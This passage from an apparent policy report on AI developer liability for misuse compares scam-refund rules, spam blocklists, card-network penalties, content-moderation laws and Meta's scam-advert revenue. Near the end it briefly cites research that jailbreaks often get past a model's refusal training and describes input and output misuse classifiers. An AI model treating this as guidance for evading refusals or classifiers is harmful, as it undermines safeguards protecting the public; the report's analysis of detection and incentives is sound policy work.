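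Preventing a scam also helps victims more than refunding them. In a survey for the regulator, only 15 per cent of victims said the scam had not affected them in the long term.

### Careless customers and false claims

Frontier Economics found no evidence for critics' prediction that customers who expected a refund would stop checking whom they paid. Only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so it could hardly have made the rest careless. The share of claims from repeat claimants was rising, but the rise began before the rule and did not speed up afterwards.

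Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims, by value, because the customer had not taken enough care. This is weak evidence that customers are careful, because to reject a claim on this ground a firm has to show gross negligence, and several firms said they could almost never do so. Some firms expected carelessness to appear first in small purchases from strangers online. The number of purchase scams did rise by more than 10 per cent, but criminals' move to smaller payments could equally explain that. Customers may also become less careful as more of them learn about the rule.

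False claims seem to be rare as well. Firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims, by value, because they concluded the customer was lying. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but the whole increase came from a few medium-sized and large firms outside the old code.

The rule may have been harder on small firms, as opponents of AI liability would expect. Yearly refund costs changed by less than 0.5 per cent of revenue for most firms, but by 2.6 per cent for one. The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence that the policy drove firms out of the market. However, Frontier Economics mentions Tred, a small financial technology company that closed in early 2025 and gave the refund rule as a main reason.

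### Sharing losses with telecoms firms and platforms

Banks were not always in the best position to stop these scams. According to figures cited by Frontier Economics, 69 per cent of cases begin on online platforms and another 12 per cent with calls or texts, yet platforms and telecoms firms pay nothing under the British rule. The Payment Systems Regulator wants both industries to do much more, and plans to publish new data at the end of 2026 on which platforms criminals use. Its experience with banks suggests that publishing data alone may not achieve much.

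Since December 2024, Singapore has made telecoms firms share the losses from some phishing scams. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as alerting customers immediately to payments, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms firm failed to filter scam texts as required, the telecoms firm pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. Like the liability shift for chip cards, these rules give a firm little reason to do more than the list requires. They also exclude scams in which the victim knowingly sends the money, the kind the British rule covers.

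In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on a similar approach for platforms. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it would have to compensate the banks that refunded the victims. This would give platforms a reason to act on reports of scams, but much less reason to look for unreported ones.

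## Spam filtering, which grew without liability

The British refund rule is evidence that firms detect more crime when they have to pay for it, but mail providers built very good spam filters although no law made them compensate recipients. Kumaran (2023) reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail keeps more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware out of inboxes. That is Google's own figure, and Kumaran doesn't give one for legitimate mail that the filter wrongly blocks. Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so if the percentage is right, at most about 15 million a day got through.

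### Why providers filter incoming mail

A mail provider bears much of the cost of the spam its users receive. It must store and process the messages, pay staff to deal with complaints, and compete with providers that let less spam through. Suppose a free mail service earns $5 a year from each of its 10 million users, and 4 per cent of them would leave for a rival with a better filter. Losing them would cost $2 million a year, so the service has a reason to spend up to that much to improve its filter, even if nobody can sue it.

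Recipients also make detection easier. Each time a user marks a message as spam, the provider gets a labelled example to train its filter on, much as banks train fraud models on payments customers have disputed.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and that it would have cost much more without firms' investment in anti-spam technology. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million a year worldwide, so spam cost other people roughly $100 for every dollar it earned. The estimates are old, but they describe a period in which firms voluntarily paid for a lot of detection. Spam still cost almost $20 billion a year despite that investment, and nobody knows how much of this could have been prevented by liability at a reasonable price.

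### How blocklists made outgoing spam expensive

Providers have much less reason to stop the spam that their own customers send. Between 2005 and 2008, about 80 to 90 per cent of spam came from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The owner of an infected computer often did not know it was infected, and most recipients of the spam were other companies' customers. An internet provider that tracked down the computer would have to pay staff to do the work and might annoy a paying customer, while strangers got most of the benefit. In the earlier model of detection spending, the provider's share of the loss would be close to zero.

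*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) describes a provider with more than four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. Security researchers typically estimated that 5 per cent of computers were infected, which would be 200,000 of this provider's customers. Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean 40,000.

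Blocklists put some of the cost of outgoing spam back on the sender's provider. A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam. It works roughly like this:

1. The operator of the list sets up email addresses that nobody uses or publishes. Mail that arrives there is almost certainly spam, so the operator lists the internet address of the machine that sent it.
2. Other mail providers check the list whenever a machine tries to deliver mail to them, and refuse connections from listed addresses.
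3. If the operator has listed the sending provider's own mail server, or a whole range of its addresses, honest customers' messages bounce too.
4. Those customers telephone the provider to complain, and some of them leave.
5. The provider disconnects or cleans up the infected computers and asks the operator to remove the listing.

Sender reputation is a more gradual version of the same idea. A receiving provider scores each network or sender on its past mail, including how often recipients reported it as spam, and uses the score to decide whether to deliver new messages, delay them, put them in the spam folder or refuse them.

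Suppose a blocklist blocks mail from 200,000 of a provider's honest customers, and one in 50 calls the provider to complain. At $10 a call, the complaints cost the provider $40,000. If cleaning up the infected computers costs $25,000, the provider will do it, even though no victim has sued. But the $40,000 depends on how many honest customers are blocked, not on how much harm the spam did, so the pressure may be far too weak or too strong. Blocklists also work partly by blocking legitimate mail, since the complaints come from people who sent no spam.

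### How much providers' records differed

To compare providers, van Eeten and colleagues used a spam trap, an internet domain that existed only to collect spam. Machines at about 138 million internet addresses connected to it between 2005 and 2008. The researchers matched these addresses to 200 internet providers in 40 countries. Ten providers accounted for about 30 per cent of the addresses worldwide, and 50 accounted for more than half. The number of these addresses often differed a hundredfold between providers of similar size, and could differ more than tenfold even within one country. Counting addresses is an imperfect way to count infected computers, because several computers can share an address and one computer can use several over time. The pattern was similar, however, when the researchers measured the volume of spam instead.

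The worst providers could probably have done much better, since competitors of the same size already did. The gaps also suggest that blocklists put too little pressure on many providers. Thirty-four providers were among the 50 largest sources of spam in all four years. Attacks changed rapidly while providers' performance stayed quite stable, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010).

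Large providers had slightly fewer spam sources per customer than small ones. Some security researchers had expected the largest providers to be the worst, because other networks could not realistically refuse their mail. Van Eeten and colleagues suggest that large providers may have automated more of the work of finding and handling infections.

Some providers tried a technical fix and stopped home computers from sending mail directly to other networks. In several cases, spam fell briefly but returned to its old level within about a month, because the infected computers had begun sending it through the provider's official mail servers.

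The evidence on government action is weaker. In a simple comparison, providers had fewer spam sources in countries that belonged to the London Action Plan, an international agreement to cooperate against spam. The result changed in some models that allowed for other differences between countries. The researchers did not compare liability rules and doubted that such rules would work unless victims could meet the burden of proof. At the time, governments were mostly trying gentler measures. Australia pressed its largest providers to prepare a voluntary code, and Germany paid for a call centre that helped people clean up their computers.

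### Penalties on the sellers' banks

Much of the spam of this period advertised drugs and pirated software. Spammers worked on commission for the sellers, who took payment by card and so needed a bank. If a seller disappeared, its bank had to cover the chargebacks, so banks that accepted such risky clients commonly held back 10 per cent of each client's revenue for three to six months. Few banks wanted the business. In one sample, more than 95 per cent of the spam advertised sites whose payments were handled by three banks.

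In 2011 Visa increased the fines for banks whose merchants broke its rules, citing illegal drug sales and counterfeit goods as examples of violations. A brand owner could now make a test purchase from a suspicious site and report it. The card network would use the payment to identify the seller's bank, then tell it to deal with the seller or face a fine. A bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to handle card payments for merchants.

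In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales operations for about two years and completed 429 purchases from them. They also obtained records of brand owners' complaints. The table shows what happened when they next tried to buy from an operation after one of its merchant accounts had gone out of use.

| Result of later purchases | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
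|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Payment through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints seem to have forced many sellers to find another bank, which could cost a seller more than $1 million in held-back revenue. Only the software sellers stopped taking successful payments more often after a complaint, and the 38 per cent is just six accounts. But one software operation told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all such operations had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because a large software company went after every operation and every new account. The complaints about drug sellers were less thorough but still hurt them, and one drug marketer said Visa was "burning us with napalm".

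The sellers adapted. Some drug sellers demanded photo identification to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers, and one marketer reported that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. Two software operations stopped selling the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about it. Others hid what they were selling by using false business codes, such as the code for a grocery or cosmetics shop. Almost 90 per cent of drug payments carried the correct code in 2010, but nearly 70 per cent carried a false one by the last two months of the study.

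The penalties therefore gave banks a strong reason to drop sellers that someone else had identified. McCoy and colleagues did not test whether banks became better at finding sellers that nobody had reported, and the false codes would have made this harder. They also did not measure whether people received less spam.

### The Gmail and Yahoo rules of 2024

Large mail providers later used their own power to refuse messages. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to:

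- authenticate the mail, so that Gmail can check that it really comes from the sender it names
- let people unsubscribe from commercial mail with one click, and act on the request within two days
- keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below a set limit.

Yahoo supported the same changes. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke the rules, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

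Authentication makes sender reputation more reliable. Without it, a criminal can put a bank's name on a message, and the recipient's complaint may damage the bank's reputation instead of the criminal's. Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 per cent, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells authentication services, so it has an interest in the rules' success. That is about 700 million fewer messages a day, compared with the nearly 15 billion that Gmail was already blocking daily. The fall does not measure spam, because many unauthenticated messages are legitimate and spammers can authenticate mail from domains they own.

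### The argument for making internet providers liable

Long before these rules, the American law professors Lichtman and Posner (2004) argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* that internet providers should bear some responsibility when their customers create or spread worms and viruses. Their argument closely resembles today's case for making AI developers liable. They were writing about malicious code, not spam, but criminals use such code to build botnets. The people who write it are hard to find and could rarely pay for the damage, which sometimes ran into billions of dollars. But internet providers could compare each customer's traffic with that customer's usual pattern, as a bank does with card payments, and slow or cut off a connection that looked hijacked. Lichtman and Posner did not choose between strict liability and negligence. Like Weil, they wanted to make the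 people with technical expertise look for the best precautions.

Other scholars had warned that liable providers would over-block, disconnecting risky customers whose presence online benefited other people. Lichtman and Posner answered that viruses also drive people offline, and harm careful and careless users alike, whereas a liable provider would charge the riskiest customers more. That assumes providers can tell which customers are risky, and misuse classifiers face the same difficulty. If too many people still went offline, Lichtman and Posner would add a subsidy, as would Weil and Shavell.

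They also considered whether liability would encourage providers to keep fewer records, the problem Jennifer Arlen raised. They suggested making the provider prove it had taken adequate precautions, or treating failure to keep records as a wrong in itself. A law on AI misuse could treat developers that delete their logs the same way.

Lichtman and Posner were right that internet providers could do much more about the harm their customers caused. The hundredfold differences between similar providers are good evidence for this. They were less convincing that this required a law. They doubted that providers could settle the matter by contract, because security obligations would change faster than anyone could renegotiate them. Blocklists partly avoided that problem, since a network can refuse another's mail without a contract between them. Lichtman and Posner similarly proposed that the United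 States and its allies could refuse all internet traffic from countries with lax rules. Still, the worst providers persisted, so liability might have worked better than blocklists alone.

### Which kind of spam AI misuse resembles

AI misuse is much more like outgoing spam because, as Weil points out, most victims cannot punish the developer by leaving. The developer also gets no automatic report when a scam succeeds. Developers have some reasons of their own to look for misuse, but they mostly lack the commercial pressure that produced good inbox filters.

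The private pressure that worked against outgoing spam is also harder to apply to AI developers. A mail server can see which network is delivering a message but usually can't tell which AI model wrote it, so nobody can build a blocklist that refuses scam messages from a careless developer's customers. A bank that receives a call from a cloned voice usually can't tell which model produced it either.

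Penalties through the card networks could work against a company that openly sells an AI tool for fraud, because a test purchase would reveal its bank. They would be much harder to use against the developer of a general-purpose model, since a test purchase would reveal only an ordinary subscription.

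## Content moderation under immunity, notice rules and fines

Websites that host users' posts, videos and adverts also run a service that some customers use to harm strangers. Since the 1990s, courts and legislatures have applied rules to them ranging from heavy liability to near-total immunity. Their record helps to show whether liability makes an intermediary detect harm more accurately or only remove more content, a question that spam filtering leaves open. The answer seems to depend largely on what a platform has to pay for.

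| Rule | When the platform pays | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (New York, 1995) | When it moderates but misses something | Not moderating |
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Almost never | Whatever moderation users and advertisers want |
| Copyright safe harbour (US, 1998) | When it ignores valid notices | Acting on notices |
| NetzDG (Germany, 2017) | When it systematically mishandles complaints | Removing doubtful posts quickly |
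| FOSTA (US, 2018) | When it knowingly assists sex trafficking or sets out to promote prostitution | Closing risky services |
| Digital Services Act (EU, 2022) | When it keeps illegal material it knows about, or neglects required procedures | Handling complaints and appeals properly |

### Prodigy and Section 230

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on one of its bulletin boards that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The brokerage sued Prodigy for libel and demanded $200 million. In 1991 a court had treated a rival service, CompuServe, like a bookshop, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or should have known about it. CompuServe had not reviewed the material. But Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive words and had board leaders who enforced its guidelines. The New York court hearing Stratton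 Oakmont's suit decided that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, responsible even for libels it had missed.

Under that ruling, moderation could increase what a service owed. Suppose users post 100 libels a year, each costing $50,000 in damages. A service that removes 95 of them pays $250,000 for the other five, plus its moderators' wages, while a service that doesn't moderate pays nothing. Jennifer Arlen's warning that liability can discourage monitoring applies here in an extreme form, because the monitoring itself created the liability. A service can also remove more posts without getting better at detecting libel. Two of Stratton Oakmont's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so a more cautious Prodigy might have deleted a useful warning.

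Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. One part stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and another protects it when it removes material in good faith. A year later, an appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* that a website keeps the first protection even after a victim complains. Someone had posted fake adverts with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, and Zeran received death threats. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make America Online liable, the company would have a reason to delete whatever anyone complained about.

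Section 230 therefore removed the penalty for moderating, but it also removed any duty to moderate. Websites still do a great deal of it, for much the same reasons that mail providers filter inboxes. They have less reason to look for harm that falls on outsiders or that earns them money. (Whether Section 230 covers text that an AI model writes is a separate dispute.)

### Notice and takedown

Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property. For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a safe harbour. A website owes no damages for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it removes material after a valid notice from the copyright owner and bans repeat infringers. It does not have to search for infringements.

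Notices are easy to send, especially if software writes them. Google Search once processed 250,000 removal requests in a year, but in 2025 it processed more than five billion, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Many of the addresses in those requests were not in Google's index to begin with. Van der Sar found in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that most addresses from the largest sender in November 2026 were also not in the index. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield checked a random sample of notices by hand for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). Nearly 30 per cent of the notices raised clear questions about their validity, and about 4 per cent targeted material that plainly was not the work in question.

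Some websites reject bad notices. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit removed 55 per cent of the 465,803 items that copyright owners reported in the first half of 2026. This suggests that Reddit does not remove reported items automatically, though nobody has checked whether it removed the right ones.

The media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, arguing that YouTube should lose its safe harbour because so many of its videos were infringing. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* puts the number of known violations at nearly 100,000. A federal court rejected Viacom's argument in 2013, and the companies settled the following year. YouTube had built Content ID, an automatic detection system, long before the case was decided. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold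 and colleagues (2026), describes Content ID as a response to legal pressure from Viacom and the music labels.

YouTube built far more than the law turned out to require. Supporters of AI liability can cite this as evidence that the threat of a large judgment encourages investment in detection, but Viacom's lawsuit can't explain all of YouTube's investment. YouTube also needed the labels and studios as business partners, and Content ID gave it a way to share advertising revenue with them.

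### How Content ID works

1. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference file, such as a song, with details of who owns it in each country.
2. YouTube turns the file into a fingerprint, a compact description meant to survive changes to the recording. Echoprint, a similar open-source system described in *Do You See What I See?* (2022), uses the timing between beat-like sounds.
3. YouTube compares every upload with its fingerprints. For music, it looks first for the same recording and then, if it finds none, for the same melody.
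4. If it finds a match, it follows the owner's instructions. It can block the video, track its audience, or give the owner its advertising revenue.
5. The uploader can dispute the claim. The owner has 30 days to reply, and if it rejects a later appeal it must file a formal takedown request, which can lead to a penalty against the uploader's channel.

YouTube says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its three copyright tools, the most powerful of which is Content ID. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID alone. By December 2024, YouTube had paid copyright owners over $12 billion through the system. Owners choose to collect advertising revenue in more than 90 per cent of claims, so they often earn money from infringing videos, whereas fraud victims have no comparable option.

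YouTube's Content ID processed 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51 per cent, and won 67 per cent of those disputes, meaning that the owner dropped, failed to defend in time or lost about 8.7 million claims. More than 99 per cent of all copyright claims and removal requests on YouTube came from 4,454 companies and other organisations.

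A low rate of disputes is weak evidence that claims are accurate. The digital rights group EFF points out that uploaders have little time or money to press YouTube for improvements, and cannot pressure it by leaving because it has no real rival. Many people may also ignore a mistaken claim if their video stays online.

Arnórsson and colleagues tested the system more directly by uploading private videos with blank screens and music whose legal status they knew. They used 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings and 790 recordings of old classical works that nobody was entitled to claim through Content ID.

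| Music in the video | Content ID claimed it | No claim |
|---|---|---|
| Protected commercial recordings | 55% | 45% |
| Classical recordings that nobody should claim | 45% | 55% |

When Content ID flagged a protected recording, it named the right work 97.9 per cent of the time. The errors seem to come mainly from the database. Content ID can't match a recording if the owner hasn't supplied a reference file, and it will enforce a false claim if someone has registered a piece they don't own. It also sometimes mistook one performance of a Bach suite for another. The 45 per cent error rate for classical music shouldn't be applied to YouTube as a whole, because classical music has many similar-sounding recordings of the same old pieces. Some owners of the unclaimed commercial recordings may also have chosen not to enforce their rights.

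The system worked much better for large companies, claiming about 90 per cent of recordings from the major labels but only about half of those from other labels. The major labels were also best able to threaten YouTube with lawsuits in 2007. If AI developers build detection mainly to satisfy the claimants they fear most, banks may get better protection than individual fraud victims.

### Matching a file and judging intent

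Copyright matching is comparatively easy because the owner supplies the work to look for. The software only has to check whether two recordings match, regardless of what the uploader intended. A similar method can find known images of child abuse, and a voice-cloning company could in principle compare each voice a customer uploads with recordings of people who have asked for protection.

Most fraud contains no distinctive content that a filter could match. Either a supplier or a thief could write "Please pay this invoice to our new account", and telling them apart requires knowing who sent the message and who owns the account. An AI developer has even less to go on when someone asks its model to write that message, because the request may not include the account number.

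Copyright has this difficulty too. American law allows some copying without permission, for example in criticism or parody, and a fingerprint match cannot show whether a clip qualifies. The audit tested only whether a work was protected or claimable, so it did not address this problem. When a decision depends on meaning or purpose, a platform that faces liability can remove doubtful material more cheaply than it can improve its judgment.

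### Germany's fines for hate speech

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) tested this fear. From January 2018, social networks with more than two million users in Germany had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. The government could fine a company up to €50 million for systematic failures. Because the law had no equivalent penalty for deleting legal posts, critics expected networks to delete almost anything people reported.

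The networks' own reports for the first half of 2018 showed something different:

| Network | Items reported | Share removed or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 11% |

All three rejected most complaints, so they were not simply deleting posts on demand. But a network could reject many groundless complaints and still delete too many borderline posts. Facebook's complaint total is also suspiciously small. The company had made the NetzDG form harder to find than its ordinary complaint button, and in 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for under-reporting complaints.

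*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared tweets from followers of far-right parties in Germany and Austria before and after the German law. Austria had no such law at the time, so its users served as a control group. Hateful language became less common and less intense in the German users' tweets about migration. Their tweets on other subjects did not change, which suggests that the law didn't make them more guarded in general.

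*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) compared attacks on refugees in German towns where many people followed the far-right party AfD on Facebook with attacks in towns where few did. After the law took effect, attacks fell by about 1 per cent more for each additional standard deviation of far-right social media use. The effect is small, and the estimate relies on the assumption that attacks would have followed the same trend in both groups of towns without the law. But it is a reduction in actual harm, which the networks' removal figures cannot measure.

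There is also evidence of over-removal. In 2023, The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, collected comments from Facebook and YouTube, noted which ones later disappeared, and had lawyers assess them. *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) reported that between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. Germany had the highest figures, but Sweden's share was above 90 per cent without a law like NetzDG. Platforms delete a lot of legal material because it breaks their own rules, and page owners and commenters delete comments as well. The study can't separate these deletions from the ones that fines encouraged, so it doesn't prove that the critics were right.

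Together, the German studies suggest that fines reduced harmful posts and that over-removal was smaller than the worst predictions, at least in the complaints that networks reported. None measured whether the networks' classifiers became more accurate.

### FOSTA and the closure of services

The American law FOSTA had a blunter effect. In April 2018 it removed Section 230 protection from websites in certain sex-trafficking cases and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. Operators could now face prison sentences and lawsuits over a small part of what their users posted.

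Craigslist, a site for classified adverts, closed its whole American personals section in March 2018, two days after Congress passed the bill. It said that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it couldn't risk all its other services. The section also served people looking for ordinary dates, but Craigslist didn't earn enough from it to justify the risk. The earlier over-blocking calculation predicts this outcome when a service gets little of the benefit and good detection is expensive.

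The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that federal prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal provision only once in almost three years. They could use older laws, and had seized Backpage, the largest site for sex adverts, five days before the president signed FOSTA. The GAO reported that the trade then spread over many smaller sites, some of which moved abroad, and that investigators found it harder to gather evidence. Some of the trade would have moved to other sites after the Backpage seizure even without FOSTA.

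*Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) surveyed sex workers. Of the 98 who answered online, 72 per cent said their income had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents chose to take part and there was no comparison group, so the survey cannot show how much FOSTA changed these risks. The evidence that the law reduced trafficking is equally weak.

FOSTA and NetzDG set different standards for liability as well as different penalties. The German law allowed a network to make individual mistakes as long as it had a working system for complaints, whereas FOSTA left a website to guess what a jury might think it had knowingly assisted. Large networks could hardly leave Germany, but Craigslist could easily drop one free section. Faced with vague liability, an AI developer would probably remove a risky feature, as Craigslist did, if it earned little from it,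 and would be more likely to invest in detection if the feature was essential to its business.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which replaced most of NetzDG, has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Under the DSA, a platform is still not liable for what users post until it knows the material is illegal, and governments cannot require it to monitor everything. A platform also does not lose this protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material, which avoids the result in *Prodigy*.

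The DSA's main change is to regulate wrongful removals as well. A platform must usually tell users why it removed their posts and let them appeal. It must suspend people who frequently send groundless notices, and publish figures on the accuracy and error rates of its automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them and pay for independent audits. The European Commission can fine these platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

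Unlike NetzDG and FOSTA, these rules give a platform a reason to avoid both false positives and missed harm. But the fines are for poor procedures and don't rise with victims' losses. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate library of adverts and obstacles to researchers. A platform could satisfy auditors and still find it unprofitable to stop the remaining few billion dollars of fraud.

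### Meta's scam adverts

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, shows what can happen when a platform earns money from misuse and doesn't pay for the losses. In late 2025, Reuters published a series of articles on internal company documents it had obtained, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta had projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which earned it about $7 billion a year.

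Meta's systems flagged many of these advertisers, but the company banned them only if it was at least 95 per cent certain that they were committing fraud. It charged flagged advertisers below that threshold more for their adverts. This made scams less profitable, but Meta also earned more from each suspicious advert it sold.

Such a high threshold makes commercial sense for a company that doesn't bear the loss. Suppose an advertiser pays $1,000 and, if it is a fraudster, takes $3,000 from victims. A platform that owes victims nothing gives up $1,000 by refusing the adverts, however obvious the fraud. If it had to repay the victims, it would expect to lose money on any advertiser with more than a one-in-three chance of being a fraudster. It would then turn away some advertisers that were probably honest, so full liability could move the threshold from too high to too low.

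In the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about $135 million. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion, but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam adverts with the highest legal risk. According to one document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

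Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but didn't give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025, and that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

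Meta's experience in China is the best evidence that it could have detected more bad adverts. In 2024, adverts that broke its rules produced about 19 per cent of its Chinese revenue. A special team cut this to 9 per cent within half a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Even so, Meta reduced enforcement after seeing that more of it would remove many bad adverts. In terms of the earlier model of detection spending, Meta stopped while the loss curve was still steep.

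Better detection would still have left Meta with hard judgments about what broke its rules. When Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff decided that only 23 per cent broke the rules. The others included offers of 80 per cent off designer goods and adverts for fake concert tickets, which staff said broke the spirit of the rules "but not the letter".

### Fines large enough to matter

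Checking every advertiser's identity would avoid some of these judgments. Meta estimated that introducing these checks worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could eventually reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. It decided to check every advertiser only where the law required it.

Taiwan did require verification, and its regulators told Meta that they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan's government says that investment scam adverts fell by 96 per cent and adverts impersonating people by 94 per cent over the past year, although it had also introduced its own AI scanner and a website for reports. Meta's tests in markets with compulsory checks found a smaller immediate fall in scam adverts, of up to 29 per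 cent.

Some of the harm moved to other countries. Meta's advertising system showed the adverts it had blocked in Taiwan more often to users elsewhere, so Meta recovered much of the revenue. This happened automatically, so the criminals did not have to look for weaker targets themselves.

Regulators also need a reliable way to measure results. Japanese officials were searching Meta's public library of adverts for scams, so Meta's staff identified the searches that officials were likely to make, ran them repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. The aim was to make such adverts "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that this also removed the adverts from Meta's platforms. It did, but Meta's staff were directing their effort towards the scams that officials would see. A law that judged AI developers by a known set of test requests could likewise lead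 them to concentrate on those requests.

Liability for victims' losses might have mattered more to Meta than the fines it expected. One internal analysis found that European and British rules making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is close to the highest estimate of the cost of checking every advertiser in the world, including lost revenue, although the two figures may not cover the same period.

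### When European platforms will have to repay banks

The EU has since chosen a much narrower form of liability. Its new Payment Services Regulation includes the 2025 deal that lets banks recover some refunds from platforms. The Council of the EU adopted the regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The rules will start to apply 18 to 21 months after official publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*), so platforms will owe nothing under them before spring 2028.

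A platform will pay only if it was told that content was fraudulent and did not remove it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The law firm Freshfields notes that negotiators discussed wider liability for platforms but dropped it. Platforms will also have to check that companies advertising financial services have permission to offer them, according to *More protection when making payments* by the consumer group BEUC.

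Suppose a criminal places an advert that imitates Clara's bank. A user reports it, and the platform does nothing. A week later, Clara calls the number in the advert and transfers €8,000 on the instructions of a fake bank employee. She tells the police and her bank, which must refund her because the criminal posed as its employee. The bank can then claim the €8,000 from the platform. If nobody had reported the advert, the bank would normally bear the loss. If Clara had fallen for a romance scam that her bank did not have to refund, the bank would have no refund to recover.

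The rule gives platforms a strong reason to read complaints, because neglecting valid ones could become expensive. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of these reports.

Courts may also have to decide whether a platform "knows" about a scam when its software gives an advert a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If that counts as knowledge, a platform could reduce its liability by scoring fewer adverts, as Prodigy could have protected itself by not reading its boards. If it does not, a platform could keep showing the advert until somebody complained.

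## What misuse detection can do for AI, and what more money would buy

Making AI developers pay for misuse losses would improve detection only if, like Meta, they have useful measures available that they haven't bought. Several developers clearly have such measures available. For some kinds of misuse, such as scam messages, a lack of information may limit detection more than a lack of money does.

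### The layers of detection

A developer that hosts its own model can catch misuse at several points. It starts by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but a determined user can often get past them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a version of Anthropic's Claude with only this protection blocked 14 per cent of a set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons.

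Misuse classifiers check the conversation separately. An input classifier scores the request, while an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence. Businesses that build products on another company's model can add their own classifiers, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

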